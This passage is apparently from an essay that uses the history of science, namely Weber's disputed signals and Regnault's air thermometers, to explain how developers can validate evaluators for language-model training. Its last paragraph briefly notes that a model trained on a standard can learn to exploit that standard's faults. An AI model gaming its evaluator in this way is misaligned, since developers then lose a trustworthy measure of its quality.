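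The philosopher Allan Franklin replied that physicists had better reasons for rejecting Weber's results than Collins allowed. In one episode, Weber reported matching signals in recordings from two detectors, but because of a time-zone error the recordings were about four hours apart, so his method had found a match where there could be none. Developers can set up such cases deliberately, for example by asking an evaluator to compare two identical models under different names. If the evaluator consistently prefers one of them, developers can tell that it is faulty without having to settle what a good answer is.

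Hasok Chang's *Inventing Temperature* (2004) offers a more constructive reply. Early scientists couldn't check whether mercury expands evenly with temperature unless they already had a thermometer they trusted. In the 1840s, the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault avoided this problem by requiring thermometers of the same type to agree with each other even when they were built differently. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass disagreed at high temperatures, while air thermometers filled to different densities agreed closely, so he preferred air thermometers.

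Chang describes the larger process as epistemic iteration, in which people use an imperfect standard to build a better one, which then corrects the first. People trusted the earliest instruments because they mostly agreed with the sense of hot and cold. Later, people trusted thermometers over their own senses, for instance when the same lukewarm water felt warm to one hand and cool to the other. Developers can likewise start with raters' judgements, find checks that agree with them on easy questions, and then rely on those checks for harder questions where raters contradict themselves or change their minds after seeing the sources.

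This answers the most sceptical reading of Collins, that nobody can improve a standard without already having a better one. It doesn't guarantee that people in a dispute will agree on which test to apply. Regnault's test could also eliminate bad thermometers without proving that the surviving type was right. That limit is more serious for language models, because judges that learned from similar text can agree closely and still all be wrong.

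Thermometry also had an advantage over preference training, because the choice of thermometer didn't change how water behaved, whereas a model trained on a standard can learn to exploit the standard's faults. A developer who has validated a standard on one model therefore has to check it again after training the next model on it.
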